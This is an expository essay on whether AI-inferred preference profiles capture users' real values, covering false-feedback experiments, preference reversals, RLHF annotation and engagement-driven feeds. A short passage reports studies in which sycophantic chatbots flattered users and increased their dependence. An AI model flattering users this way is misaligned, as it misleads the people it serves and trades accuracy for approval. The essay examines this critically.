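But people can reject correct results for bad reasons. In some trials, the computer forced the cursor toward the face the participant didn't want, then showed the face she did want in its place. Participants rejected the face they had wanted 59% of the time, with high confidence, and were less likely to choose it when they saw the same pair again. A user who has just struggled with a clumsy menu might reject an accurate profile for a similar reason, and might then come to believe that the profile was wrong. Some changes of preference after false feedback last at least a week.

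### A false record and a wrong interpretation

These experiments are only partly comparable to a confirmation screen, because a switched answer is a false record of something the person did, while an inferred weight is an interpretation of her actual behavior. Ruth never chose "75 euros", so she has no memory of a choice to check the figure against.

This could make an error harder for Ruth to catch. The Swedish voters could have remembered marking the other end of the scale, but Ruth can only ask herself whether 75 euros sounds right, and her clicks do fit that figure. If the large type swayed her choices, reviewing them would still seem to confirm the figure.

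It could also make the error easier to reject. To deny a mark on her own questionnaire, a voter had to believe either that she had made a mistake or that a stranger had tricked her, so trusting the paper was reasonable. Ruth, by contrast, can accept every click as her own and still say that the website misunderstood her because it ignored the noise from the street. The Argentines who complained that the questions had missed their real political concerns made the same kind of objection. People who read the AI's account of their chats also rejected many of its conclusions without denying what they had said.

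The Swedish political score falls in between, because it was a correct count of false answers. People who accepted it were wrong about which answers they had given, but not about what those answers implied. The result doesn't show how many people would accept a wrong interpretation of a correct record. To find that out, researchers would have to leave people's real choices unchanged and falsify only the profile.

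## Kidney allocation: how false AI feedback about values affects choices

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, told American participants that an AI model had worked out what they cared about when deciding who should get a donated kidney. They left participants' real answers unchanged and falsified only this profile. Their website used no model and gave each person one of two conclusions at random.

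In every choice, participants decided which of two hypothetical 40-year-olds should receive a kidney. One would live longer after the transplant, and the other had more dependents, meaning children who relied on them for at least half of their support. The researchers calculated the percentage of each participant's choices that favored life expectancy over number of dependents.

### Feedback after ten choices

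In the first of three studies, 91 people chose ten times which of two patients should get a kidney. One patient always had 20 years to live and no dependents, while the other had four dependents and between 1 and 19 years to live. Each participant then read that, according to the AI model, they cared "a lot" about either life expectancy or dependents. Afterward they made the same ten choices in a new order, without being told that the choices were the same.

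The feedback had no effect. Chan and colleagues think participants may already have settled on a rule, which was easy to do because the pairs were so similar. For instance, someone could decide to help the parent whenever the parent would live at least five years.

The wording may have mattered just as much. Someone who always helps the parent can believe that she cares a lot about life expectancy and keep doing so, because she may care even more about dependents. Even participants who fully believed the AI therefore had little reason to choose differently, so this study is weak evidence that people resist false profiles.

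### Feedback before the first choice

In the second study, with 322 people, the feedback now came before any choices between patients. The AI had supposedly based it on participants' ratings of 14 statements about what should matter in allocating kidneys, such as a patient's race. None of the statements mentioned life expectancy, dependents or age. The feedback also now compared two features, telling participants that they cared more about life expectancy than about dependents, or the reverse. About half of the people who received feedback had to say right away whether they agreed with it. Everyone then made 20 choices in which both life expectancy and dependents varied.

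The third study, with 369 people, dropped the question about agreement. Some participants were told that their feedback came from a test by "expert psychologists" rather than an AI. The table shows the average percentage of choices that favored life expectancy.

| Feedback | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 45% | 40% |
| AI: life expectancy matters more to you | 56% | 45% |
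| The same, plus "do you agree?" | 56% | – |
| AI: dependents matter more to you | 40% | 42% |
| The same, plus "do you agree?" | 49% | – |
| Psychologists: life expectancy matters more to you | – | 60% |
| Psychologists: dependents matter more to you | – | 42% |

In the second study, AI feedback about life expectancy raised the average from 45% to 56%, or by about two choices in 20. If the feedback had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the predicted direction about 5.6% of the time (p = 0.056), just above the usual 5% cutoff. Counting differences in both directions would roughly double the p-value.

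The people who also had to say whether they agreed averaged 56% too. Chan and colleagues compared both groups with the same 65 people in the control group, so the two results aren't independent. If those 65 happened to care unusually little about life expectancy, the feedback would look effective in both comparisons.

Feedback about dependents had no clear effect in either study. Chan and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to form an opinion about dependents than about years to live, since a patient could have at most four dependents but up to 20 years to live. If so, a false profile may influence people most when they are least sure what they think.

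In the third study, the same sentence about life expectancy moved choices by 20 percentage points when it came from psychologists (p < 0.001), but by five when it came from the AI (p = 0.15). The two control groups also differed by five points, although both did the same task. The AI's effect in the second study may have been partly chance, but all three comparisons for AI feedback about life expectancy went in the expected direction, so a small effect seems more likely than none.

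The difference between the psychologist and AI results could come from the profession or from the word "expert", which the AI's feedback lacked, so the experiment doesn't show that people trust psychologists more than AI. The researchers also excluded 59 people who could not correctly report their feedback or its source. The control group received no feedback, so this check probably removed inattentive people mainly from the other groups, which makes comparisons with the control group less reliable.

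### Agreeing with opposite descriptions

The question about agreement comes closest to Ruth's confirmation screen. Of the people whom the AI had supposedly found to put life expectancy first, 49 agreed and 18 disagreed. For dependents, 46 agreed and 21 disagreed. In all, 95 of 134 people (71%) agreed with a conclusion that the researchers had assigned at random. (The paper's numbers don't quite match, because it gives the size of the life-expectancy group as 60 and not 67. The counts of 49 and 18 do reproduce the group's average of 56%, so the mistake is probably in the group size.)

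Many people who accepted the description they were given would apparently have accepted the opposite one too. About 73% of one group accepted that they cared more about life expectancy, and 69% of the other accepted that they cared more about dependents. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so these percentages estimate how many people in general would accept each description. They add up to 142%, so at least 42% of people would have accepted whichever one they were given. With groups this small, the true minimum could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

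This is more reasonable than it sounds, since participants had not yet seen any patients. Many probably had no settled view on whether years of life matter more than children, so the AI's answer was as good as any they could have given.

People who disagreed with the feedback went on to choose against it. Those who had rejected the description that put dependents first favored life expectancy in 81% of their choices, compared with 19% for those who had rejected the opposite description. The same pattern would appear if the feedback had no influence on anyone, so it doesn't show that people were trying to prove the AI wrong.

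Suppose that 40 of every 100 people always favor life expectancy, the other 60 always favor dependents, and nothing they read changes this. Suppose also that everyone given a correct description accepts it, and half of those given a wrong one accept it. If the AI tells all 100 that they put life expectancy first, 30 will disagree, all of whom favor dependents. If it tells them that they put dependents first, 20 will disagree, all of whom favor life expectancy. In both cases, everyone who disagrees will choose against the feedback every time, because only people it describes wrongly reject it.

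The people who agree with the feedback will seem to have followed it, for the same reason. In this example, 70 people agree that they put life expectancy first, and 40 of them (57%) do favor it. Of the 80 who agree that they put dependents first, 20 (25%) favor life expectancy. The feedback did nothing in this example, yet the 32-point gap looks like a powerful effect. In the actual study, the corresponding figures were 69% and 34%.

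Measuring the feedback's effect requires comparing whole groups, including the people who disagreed, because only the whole groups were alike beforehand. Among people who answered the question about agreement, the groups averaged 56% and 49%, a gap of seven points. Chan and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from people's agreement or disagreement.

The answers still contain some information about people's values. Those who said no ended up further from the control group's 45% than those who said yes, so a "no" predicted later choices better than a "yes" did. This is what we would expect if people with a firm view reject a wrong description and people without one accept whatever they read. Only 39 people said no, so this result is tentative.

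### Why a false description might influence someone

One explanation for the high rate of agreement is the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept a vague description of their personality as accurate. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated it in 1949 by giving a class of students a personality test and then handing them all the same description. Most thought it fitted them well. Such descriptions seem accurate because they are true of nearly everyone. An example is the statement that a person is sometimes too critical of herself. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect*, which describes a fake online test for psychology students, concludes that people can't judge the quality of a test by how believable its results feel.

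Most people care a lot about life expectancy, so telling them that they do is a Barnum statement. They should find it easier to reject the more specific claim that they care about life expectancy more than about dependents. The Barnum effect also explains only why people agree with a description, not why they would act on it, and the feedback that most resembled a Barnum statement had no effect on choices.

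Self-perception theory, which the American psychologist Daryl Bem set out at length in 1972, does connect how people are described with how they act. It proposes that when people's feelings about something are weak or unclear, they infer their attitude from their own behavior, much as an outsider would. Someone who notices that she has taken the bus every day for a month may conclude that she likes buses. False feedback can exploit this habit by misreporting what a person's behavior implies. The theory would also explain why the feedback's timing might matter. Participants in the first kidney study had just made ten choices they could consult when they received the feedback, while those in the later studies had made none. However, the researchers also changed the wording and the pairs of patients, so it is unclear which change made the difference.

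In labeling, one person tells another what kind of person she is. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* describes a classic study in which people who were called "charitable" after donating were more likely to donate again than donors who were not. They may have learned something about themselves from the label, or gained a reputation to live up to.

Labels can influence people even when they are only implied. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, argued that people read targeted advertisements as statements about themselves. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of their experiments. After browsing the internet for ten minutes, 188 students all saw the same ad for an invented restaurant that served "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers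 told some students that the ad had been chosen for them because of their browsing, told others that it was based on facts such as their age and gender, and gave the rest no explanation.

Students who thought the ad reflected their browsing were more likely to say it implied they had sophisticated tastes in food, and were more interested in buying a discount coupon for the restaurant. Targeting by age and gender did not affect interest in the coupon. In another experiment, people who believed they were shown an ad for a "green" product because of their browsing saw themselves as greener and were more willing to donate to an environmental charity. This suggests that the ad affected more than their opinion of the product.

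Inferred values should make effective labels for the same reason, because they are also based on what someone has done. Ruth may start to think of herself as thrifty if the rental site tells her that her own clicks show she cares about rent. Hearing that people her age care about rent would teach her nothing about herself in particular.

In one of the experiments by Summers and colleagues, ads for outdoor products had no effect on people who had no interest in outdoor activities. The researchers conclude that targeting must be accurate to change how people see themselves. But the label only has to seem plausible. An algorithm doesn't have to infer it correctly, since the restaurant ad worked although every student saw it, whatever they had browsed. Ruth would probably dismiss a profile that called her a lover of penthouses, but a figure of 75 euros could be wrong by half and still seem plausible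 to her.

Plausibility isn't enough for feedback to change people's choices either. Most people could plausibly put dependents first, and the control groups in the kidney studies did so in more than half of their choices. Feedback about dependents still had no clear effect, perhaps because it matched what people already thought.

### Flattering profiles

A description can also appeal to people because it is pleasant. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people played an investment game and then read invented predictions about how they would invest and how well they would do. Each person read one prediction supposedly from an AI, one from astrology and one from personality psychology. Half received favorable predictions and half unfavorable ones. For women with a bachelor's degree, the reference group in the researchers' statistical model, the estimated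 perceived validity of a favorable AI prediction was 5.1 on a 7-point scale. Unfavorable predictions scored 1.19 points lower, just below the midpoint.

Participants rated the AI's predictions as more valid than those from astrology, and about as valid as those from personality psychology. But people who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI's. People who did better on a reasoning test and enjoyed thinking more were not significantly more or less likely to consider the AI's predictions valid. The predictions were about future success, not values, so the results may not carry over exactly. But they give a reason to distrust a user's agreement with any flattering profile, because someone who accepts that she is generous might have rejected equally strong evidence that she is stingy.

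People can also accept a flattering description without acting on it. In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) asked people in New York, shortly before the 2016 American presidential election, to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as experience and courage. For 69 of the 122 people in the analysis, the experimenters secretly moved an average of 8.5 answers closer to the middle of the scale. They then counted the answers with the participant and announced that most were "open-minded".

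Of the people with altered answers, 94% justified this result, about the same share as in the control group, where 90% justified their real results. One who had favored Clinton said, "I'd like to think I'm a little moderate." But participants' ratings of the candidates' competence did not become more moderate. The average gap between the candidates' ratings was 53 points for people with altered answers and 48 for the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

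An online version with 498 people gave a similar result. More than 70% of each candidate's supporters justified their apparent open-mindedness, and they still preferred their own candidate. Online participants needed only three neutral answers out of 12 to be told they had an "open-minded attitude". Clinton's and Trump's supporters had both averaged more than two neutral answers before the researchers changed anything, so accepting the label required little self-deception. Strandberg and colleagues acknowledge that people might have reacted differently if the same answers had been labeled "wishy-washy".

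In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had used a chatbot that flattered them rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The flattery was in the chatbot's replies rather than in a profile of the user, but a company that judged its profiles by whether users liked them or came back could also end up favoring flattering profiles over accurate ones.

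A flattering chatbot doesn't necessarily push people further toward what they already favor. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to a chatbot with ordinary instructions made people's choices more alike. Instructing the chatbot to be more flattering weakened this effect for one of the two models tested, but people's choices didn't become more varied than the control group's with either model. Participants also moved toward the considerations the AI had raised, so what a chatbot mentions may influence people more than how much it praises them.

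### How long the changes last

The effect would matter more to Ruth if it lasted until she signed a lease. The kidney studies measured choices only in the same session as the feedback, so the evidence on how long the effect lasts comes from experiments in which researchers switched people's answers.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated their card trick with 40 people, again switching the chosen face in three of 15 choices. Participants later saw all the pairs again and chose once more. They repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time when there had been no switch, but only 56.6% of the time after a switch. When they finally rated the faces one by one, they also gave higher ratings to rejected faces that the experimenter had presented as chosen.

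A second experiment tested whether people came to like the rejected face more just because they had looked at it for longer. Some people looked at the rejected face for ten seconds without being led to believe that they had chosen it. They chose their original face again 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% for people who had experienced a switch. Believing that they had chosen the face therefore seems to have had an effect beyond that of looking at it. But everything happened within minutes, in one session, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts.

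With faces, the effect seems to fade. Taya, Gupta and colleagues found that switches reduced people's preference for the face they originally chose when they rated the faces about six minutes later (*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 2014). When 25 of the participants rated the faces again online, an average of 16 days later, their ratings showed no sign of the effect. A sample this size could miss a small lasting change, but the ratings after switched and unswitched choices were almost identical.

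Changes in political attitudes lasted longer. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments at a Swedish university, with 140 and 232 people. Participants marked how much they agreed with 12 proposals, such as returning control of schools to the national government. A tablet then moved two of their answers to the other side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and after about a week.

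A week later, participants still took the side opposite their original answer for 41% of the false answers they had accepted in the first experiment, and 47% in the second. For unaltered answers, the figures were 12% and 17%. But this comparison exaggerates the effect, for the same reason that the kidney participants' agreement was misleading. People tended to correct false answers when they were confident of their original ones, so the false answers they accepted were more often about proposals on which they had been unsure. They might have changed their minds about those anyway.

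Comparing all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones avoids this problem. By that measure, the false feedback moved attitudes by about 12 or 13 millimeters on a 100-millimeter scale within minutes. After a week, the shift was about 5 millimeters in the first experiment and 7 in the second. The effect had shrunk by 40 to 64%, and it might have disappeared with more time.

Strandberg and colleagues also tested whether giving reasons strengthens a false belief about oneself. Half of the participants only read their supposed answers aloud, and the other half also explained them. Among people who let a false answer stand, those who explained it shifted about 10 millimeters further. The researchers took this to mean that people had persuaded themselves with their own arguments.

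Another possible explanation is that having to explain their answers may have helped the more confident people notice the false ones, leaving those who were least sure of their views and easiest to move. People who had to explain corrected somewhat more of the false answers (53 to 56%, against 44 to 46%), although this difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers counted all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, explaining added only about 3 millimeters to the shift, which could have been chance. In the second experiment, people who talked for longer in support of a false answer did not shift significantly further either.

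A rental site might ask Ruth to explain why 75 euros seems right, hoping to make her think. She might then realize the figure is wrong. If she doesn't, she may find a reason to believe it, and the site could mistake her explanation for evidence that its estimate was correct.

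## Preference reversals: when two kinds of behavior imply different values

In the false-feedback experiments, researchers misled people about their own values. But people can also give conflicting accounts of their values when nobody misleads them. Suppose the rental site asks Ruth how much extra rent she would pay for a shorter commute, instead of showing her pairs of flats. Her answer might imply that ten minutes are worth 120 euros a month to her, although her clicks implied 75. Both figures come from Ruth, and the site has to decide which to show on the confirmation screen.

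In a preference reversal, a person ranks two options one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. Psychologists have studied these reversals mostly with gambles.

### The safe bet and the long shot

One pair of bets appears again and again in this research. The safe bet offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The long shot offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. Someone who played each bet many times would win almost the same amount per play:

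Safe bet: (35 × 4 − 1 × 1) / 36 ≈ $3.86

Long shot: (11 × 16 − 25 × 1.50) / 36 ≈ $3.85

Many people say they would rather play a safe bet than a long shot. But when a researcher asks for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, the same people often name a higher price for the long shot, such as $5.50 compared with $4 for the safe bet.

These two answers imply different preference weights. Leaving aside the small losses, the safe bet's chance of winning is about 67 percentage points higher, and the long shot's prize is $12 larger. Someone who chooses the safe bet acts as if each extra dollar of prize counts for less than 5.6 points of probability. When she prices the long shot higher, she acts as if it counts for more. A model fitted to her choices would therefore put more weight on the chance of winning, relative to the size of the prize, than a model fitted to her prices. A more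 elaborate formula would have the same problem if it gave each bet a single score that determined both the choice and the price.

### How often people reverse

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted this pattern before they tested for it. In earlier work, they had noticed that people's choices between bets depended mostly on the chances of winning, while the prices people put on bets depended mostly on the amounts they could win or lose. They therefore designed pairs in which one bet had the better chance of winning and the other had the larger prize.

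In their first experiment, 173 students chose between imaginary bets and named selling prices for them about an hour later. Of these students, 127 (73%) priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. On a four-point scale, students rated their preference for the safe bet about as strong when they later reversed it (3.10) as when they didn't (3.06), so they had not been choosing at random between bets they liked equally.

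In another experiment, 14 men played the bets for real on a roulette wheel. They made each decision three times, and before the final round the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and encouraged them to reconsider. They still often reversed their preferences. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1973) also reports frequent reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, even with bets that would lose money on average.

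The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists had failed to motivate people. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they set out to discredit the result as it applied to economics. They paid one group a fixed $7 and let another group play one of their decisions for real. In case the word "sell" made people ask for too much out of a habit of bargaining, they ran a second experiment that asked for the amount of money that would be exactly as good as the bet. People's preferences still reversed despite these changes.

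The table shows how often people's prices contradicted their choices.

| Experiment | Of those choosing the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Of those choosing the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary bets, selling prices | 83% | 6% |
| The same, buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| The same, real bets, selling prices | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, fixed payment | 59% | 11% |
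| The same, real stakes | 73% | 13% |

Careless mistakes would produce some reversals in both directions, so the best evidence for a systematic effect is that one direction is much more common. But the size of this imbalance depends on how reversals are counted, as Braga (2003) points out in the review *Preference Reversal*. With real stakes, Grether and Plott's participants priced the long shot higher in 82% of cases, and in 32% of those they had chosen the safe bet. In the few cases where they priced the safe bet higher, they had chosen the long shot 46% of the time, so the usual imbalance disappears by this measure. Real stakes also made the usual reversal more common as a share of safe choices, but slightly less common as a share of all decisions, where it fell from 29% to 26%.

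### Why the form of the answer matters

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people price a bet by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting downward for everything else. The prize is already in dollars, like the price, while a probability takes effort to translate into money, so people don't adjust far enough. This hardly affects the safe bet, which needs only a small adjustment, but it leaves the price of the long shot too high. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. Psychologists use the term "compatibility" for the general idea that a feature counts for more when it is in the same form as the answer.

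Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the relative size of the prizes was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). The more the long shot could lose compared with the safe bet, the more people chose the safe bet (0.82), but this difference had no such effect on prices.

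Another experiment suggests that in most reversals, people's prices are inconsistent with their other answers. Braga describes how Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) had people choose between each bet and a fixed amount of cash. The researchers analyzed 620 reversals in which the cash fell between the person's two prices. In 66% of these cases, people preferred the cash to either bet, although they had priced the long shot above it. In another 18%, they had overpriced the long shot and underpriced the safe bet. People's choices contradicted each other in only 10% of cases. But consistent choices don't prove that choices show what people really want, since the choices could share a bias.

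Compatibility can't be the whole explanation either. Robin Cubitt, Alistair Munro and Chris Starmer asked people to value each bet by stating what chance of winning £10 would be just as good. If compatibility alone caused reversals, answering in probabilities should have made people overvalue the safe bet, and most reversals should have gone the other way. Instead, the two kinds of reversal were about equally common. A second tendency may have offset the first. When people choose, they often pick the option that is better on the feature they consider most important, but when they name an amount, they weigh the features more evenly.

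This second tendency also appears outside gambling. In an Israeli study that Braga reviews, people considered two road-safety programs. One would limit deaths to 500 a year for $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. Of these people, 67% chose the more expensive program, as if preventing a death were worth more than about $614,000. Other people saw the same programs with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the two equally good. Only 4% gave an answer that implied a preference for the more expensive program. Braga warns that the question didn't make clear what "equivalent" meant, and some people may simply have calculated the cost per life saved. Even so, a government trying to infer how much its citizens value safety could reach nearly opposite conclusions depending on which method it used.

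Researchers found a smaller effect of the same kind when people compared a cheaper flat with one closer to campus. People favored the cheaper flat more often when they chose between the two than when they stated a rent that would make both equally attractive. If Ruth is like them, the site will infer a lower value for her commuting time from her clicks than from her answer to a direct question about rent.

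### What people did when they saw the conflict

After the roulette experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the 14 men, who had made the usual reversal, and tried to persuade them to change their answers. If a man was reluctant, the interviewer became more and more insistent. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three more did so after seeing how someone could exploit the inconsistency to take their points, and two refused to change anything.

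The counts don't show which answers the nine men changed. The interviewer was insistent, so it's hard to know whether they preferred their new answers or just wanted to end the conversation. Several men gave sensible reasons for the conflict. One said that a bet's worth changed for him when he was no longer comparing it with something. Another saw that he was using one model for choosing and another for pricing, and said that neither could be really accurate. But he considered them good enough for betting and wouldn't change them.

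Lichtenstein and Slovic also released a transcript of an interview with one student who stood by his conflicting answers. The bets were the classic pair, with 100 points in place of each dollar. He had chosen the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, the most he could win from it. He had priced the long shot at 500, then 650, then 550. He explained that he had about a one-third chance of winning, and 550 is about a third of the 1,600-point prize. This fits the idea that people start from the prize, because his calculation ignored the probable loss of 150 points. With the loss included, the bet's average return is about 385 points.

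Lichtenstein pointed out that he had put a higher price on the bet he liked less. He thought this was strange but didn't mind. She then demonstrated a money pump, a series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave a person poorer. He would buy the long shot from her for 550 points, since he had said it was worth that much. He would swap it for the safe bet, which he preferred. Finally, he would sell her the safe bet for 401 points, one more than the price he had put on it. He would then have no bets and 149 fewer points, and she could start again.

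The student saw the problem at once, laughed, and said he might change something, but he didn't like any of the possible changes. He could lower his price for the long shot to 399, but he said this would be "just to make myself look rational", and he wouldn't really sell at that price. He could choose the long shot instead, but he would be happier playing the safe bet. He had changed nothing by the end of the interview.

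He accepted the argument that his answers conflicted but stood by each one, so his response doesn't fit neatly into accepting, revising or rejecting. Anyone acting for him might reasonably use his choice to pick a bet to play and his price to decide when to sell one. He would lose money only if someone could make him go through the whole series of trades. Using a single set of weights would mean overriding an answer he still believed in.

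### Learning from real losses

Other researchers took real money from people who reversed, since an interviewer's imaginary trades may seem like a debating trick. In an experiment by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien (1985), which Braga summarizes, people chose between and priced six pairs of bets, then repeated the task. The experimenters told one group that they might carry out any trades consistent with the participants' answers, but didn't mention the money pump. After the first round, they put this group through one cycle of trades for every pair on which they had reversed. Someone who priced the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3, but chose the safe bet, would lose $2 of their initial $7.

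People in this group averaged 2.42 reversals before losing money and 1.60 afterward. The group that never faced the money pump went from 1.89 to 1.68. The larger drop in the first group is only limited evidence that losing money reduced reversals, because that group started higher and both groups ended up reversing about equally often. The gap between the conflicting prices also shrank in both groups, from $3.27 to $1.77 with the money pump and from $4.79 to $3.41 without it. Experience with the task probably explains some of the change.

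Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) gave 83 people three pairs of bets, one pair at a time, and repeated the costly trades on each pair until the person's prices agreed with their choice. On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they took an average of 1.7 cycles to become consistent. Five of them reversed again on the second pair, and none did on the third. Another 11 people reversed for the first time on the second pair. On the third pair, one of the 40 people who had already lost money reversed, compared with six of the 43 who had not.

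These people clearly learned something, but they may not have learned which bet they preferred. Braga points out that participants had no chance of playing the bets, so their preferences between them didn't affect the outcome. Any consistent pair of answers stopped the losses, even one that misstated what the person liked.

In later experiments, Todd Cherry, Thomas Crocker and Jason Shogren found that people who had been through a money pump revised their answers mainly by lowering their prices for the long shot, according to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden's *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007). The effect carried over to imaginary lotteries in which the prize was an experience such as seeing a grizzly bear. Cherry and Shogren later got similar results just by explaining the money pump with hypothetical examples, so people didn't need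 to lose anything to revise their answers. The participants also tended to lower their prices for other unlikely prizes, even outside this kind of task. Some may have corrected an old mistake, while others may have become wary of long shots in general.

### Constructed or discovered

Slovic came to see reversals as evidence that people often have no stored ranking to report. He argued in 1995 that people form preferences while answering, and that the wording of the question, time pressure and many other circumstances affect the result. A preference formed this way is called a constructed preference. If Ruth's preference between two flats is constructed, it may be a mistake to ask which of her two figures is real, because she had no exact figure before someone asked.

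Plott disagreed. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, that people have stable preferences but need practice to act on them. At first, they respond erratically to an unfamiliar task. With experience and feedback, they learn what they want, and eventually they learn to anticipate how other people will behave. On this view, the students in the early experiments were new to the task, so their conflicting answers show little about their settled values.

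Plott drew on an experiment that Cox and Grether described in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1993). People in groups of five bid to sell a bet. Whoever asked for the least sold it at the second-lowest price, and the others played it. Each group repeated this five times for each bet. Among people whose pay depended on the results, 75% of those who chose the safe bet initially priced the long shot higher, but only 28% did by the fifth auction. Over the same auctions, the share of those who chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher rose from 8% to 33%. Overall, contradictions fell from 29 to about 18 of 60 cases, and those that remained looked more like random mistakes.

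But people may have been copying the market price instead of discovering their preferences. Loomes and colleagues point out that the second-lowest price in a group of five is lower than what most members asked for. Anyone who takes that price as a hint will lower her own, and the effect should be greatest for long shots, whose value is hardest to judge. Participants in Cox and Grether's experiment tended to move toward previous market prices.

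Such learning can be misleading, as a study of coffee mugs shows. People in groups of ten bid repeatedly in auctions where either the second-ranked or the ninth-ranked bid set the price. Over time, buyers offered more and sellers asked for less when the second-ranked bid set the price, but the opposite happened with the ninth. If practice had revealed how much people valued a mug, bids in both auctions should have moved toward the same amounts. When Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets that controlled for this problem, the gap between buying and selling prices still shrank, but preference reversals did not.

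Other evidence supports Plott. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reexamined earlier experiments and found that payments that reward honest answers bring prices and choices closer together. With such payments, stable preferences plus random mistakes explained the results as well as any model could. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that the same explanation could also account for people's answers when they saw the bets played out, even if they won no money, but not when the bets were purely imaginary.

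Both accounts could be right about different decisions. Someone who plays a bet several times learns that the long shot usually loses, which gives her a reason to lower her price. But Ruth might rent only a few flats in her life, and she can't try living in each one before she answers. She may therefore largely construct her preference when she sees the confirmation screen, and the screen will influence what she comes to prefer.

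To test whether people are discovering a preference or constructing one, an interviewer could challenge only the price with half of them and only the choice with the other half. If both groups settled on the same bet, they would probably be discovering a preference they already had. If each group just changed whichever answer was challenged, the revised answers would mainly reflect the interviewer's questions. A person could still come to endorse a preference she had constructed this way, but her endorsement would not show that she had held it all along.

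### Are annotators' answers preferences?

AI developers have a similar problem when they train chatbots on people's choices between replies. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers put too much effort into combining these choices and too little into checking whether they reflect preferences at all. Someone comparing replies may have no opinion and choose only because the task requires it, or she may construct a preference on the spot. She may also have a real preference about something the developer didn't mean to ask, for instance if she takes "helpful" to mean comforting when the developer meant informative.

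These answers can look identical in the data but need different treatment. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend discarding or discounting answers from people with no opinion, asking more carefully when preferences are constructed, and fixing the instructions when people misunderstand them. To tell the cases apart, they propose repeating questions on different days, rewording them and changing their order. An answer that stays the same is more likely to reflect a genuine preference. They note that these checks won't catch misunderstandings, since someone can misread "helpful" the same way every time.

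They also looked for inconsistency in two existing collections of ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. In PRISM, scores for about 20% of pairs of similar prompts differed by 15 points or more, and about 27% of annotators had at least one such pair. In PluriHarms, all 14 pairs showed differences this large, and 91% of annotators had at least one such pair. Because one inconsistency is enough to count a person, a 16% chance of an inconsistency on each pair would produce about the same 91% if everyone rated all 14 pairs. Small differences between similar prompts may also justify different scores.

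Repeating a question doesn't reveal a preference reversal. The student in the transcript chose the safe bet all three times and priced the long shot higher every time, so he would pass a test that repeated either question alone. The conflict appears only when someone asks both. For Ruth's site, this would mean asking her to name a rent as well as recording her clicks, and asking her more before acting on either if the two differed widely.

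### Clicks and stated wishes

A social media feed can create the same kind of conflict between what people do and what they say they want. The company tracks users' clicks, replies and viewing time, and ranks posts to increase them. But many users say they regret how they spend their time there. When a user scrolls for an hour and then wishes she had gone to bed, the company usually records the scrolling but not the regret.

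Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan have modeled users with two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one reflective. The company in their model sincerely wants to make users happy but sees only their behavior. A simplified version shows why behavior alone isn't enough. Suppose a user opens the app to read a message from a friend, which is worth 3 to her on reflection. After every post, there is some chance that she impulsively reads another, and each extra post reduces the value of her visit by 0.5, because she would rather have spent the time elsewhere.

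If the chance is 50%, she reads two posts on average and gains 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. If the company makes the posts harder to resist and the chance rises to 80%, she reads five and gains 3 − 2 = 1. At 90%, she would read ten and lose 1.5 overall, so if she thinks ahead she deletes the app. The company sees her reading more and more, which looks like growing satisfaction, until she leaves. In the full model, engagement can also rise because the posts get better and users are happier. The company can't tell these cases apart just from how long people stay.

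Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared behavior with stated wishes on Twitter. They asked users about posts that the site's engagement-based algorithm had chosen for them and posts they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed more angry posts and more hostility toward political opponents, and users said such posts made them feel worse about the other side. They did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm had chosen.

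This conflict is more direct than the one between choosing and pricing bets, because the users judged the posts that the algorithm had selected from their behavior. It also differs from the case of the student, who stood by both of his answers. Someone who regrets scrolling has already rejected that behavior, much like Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

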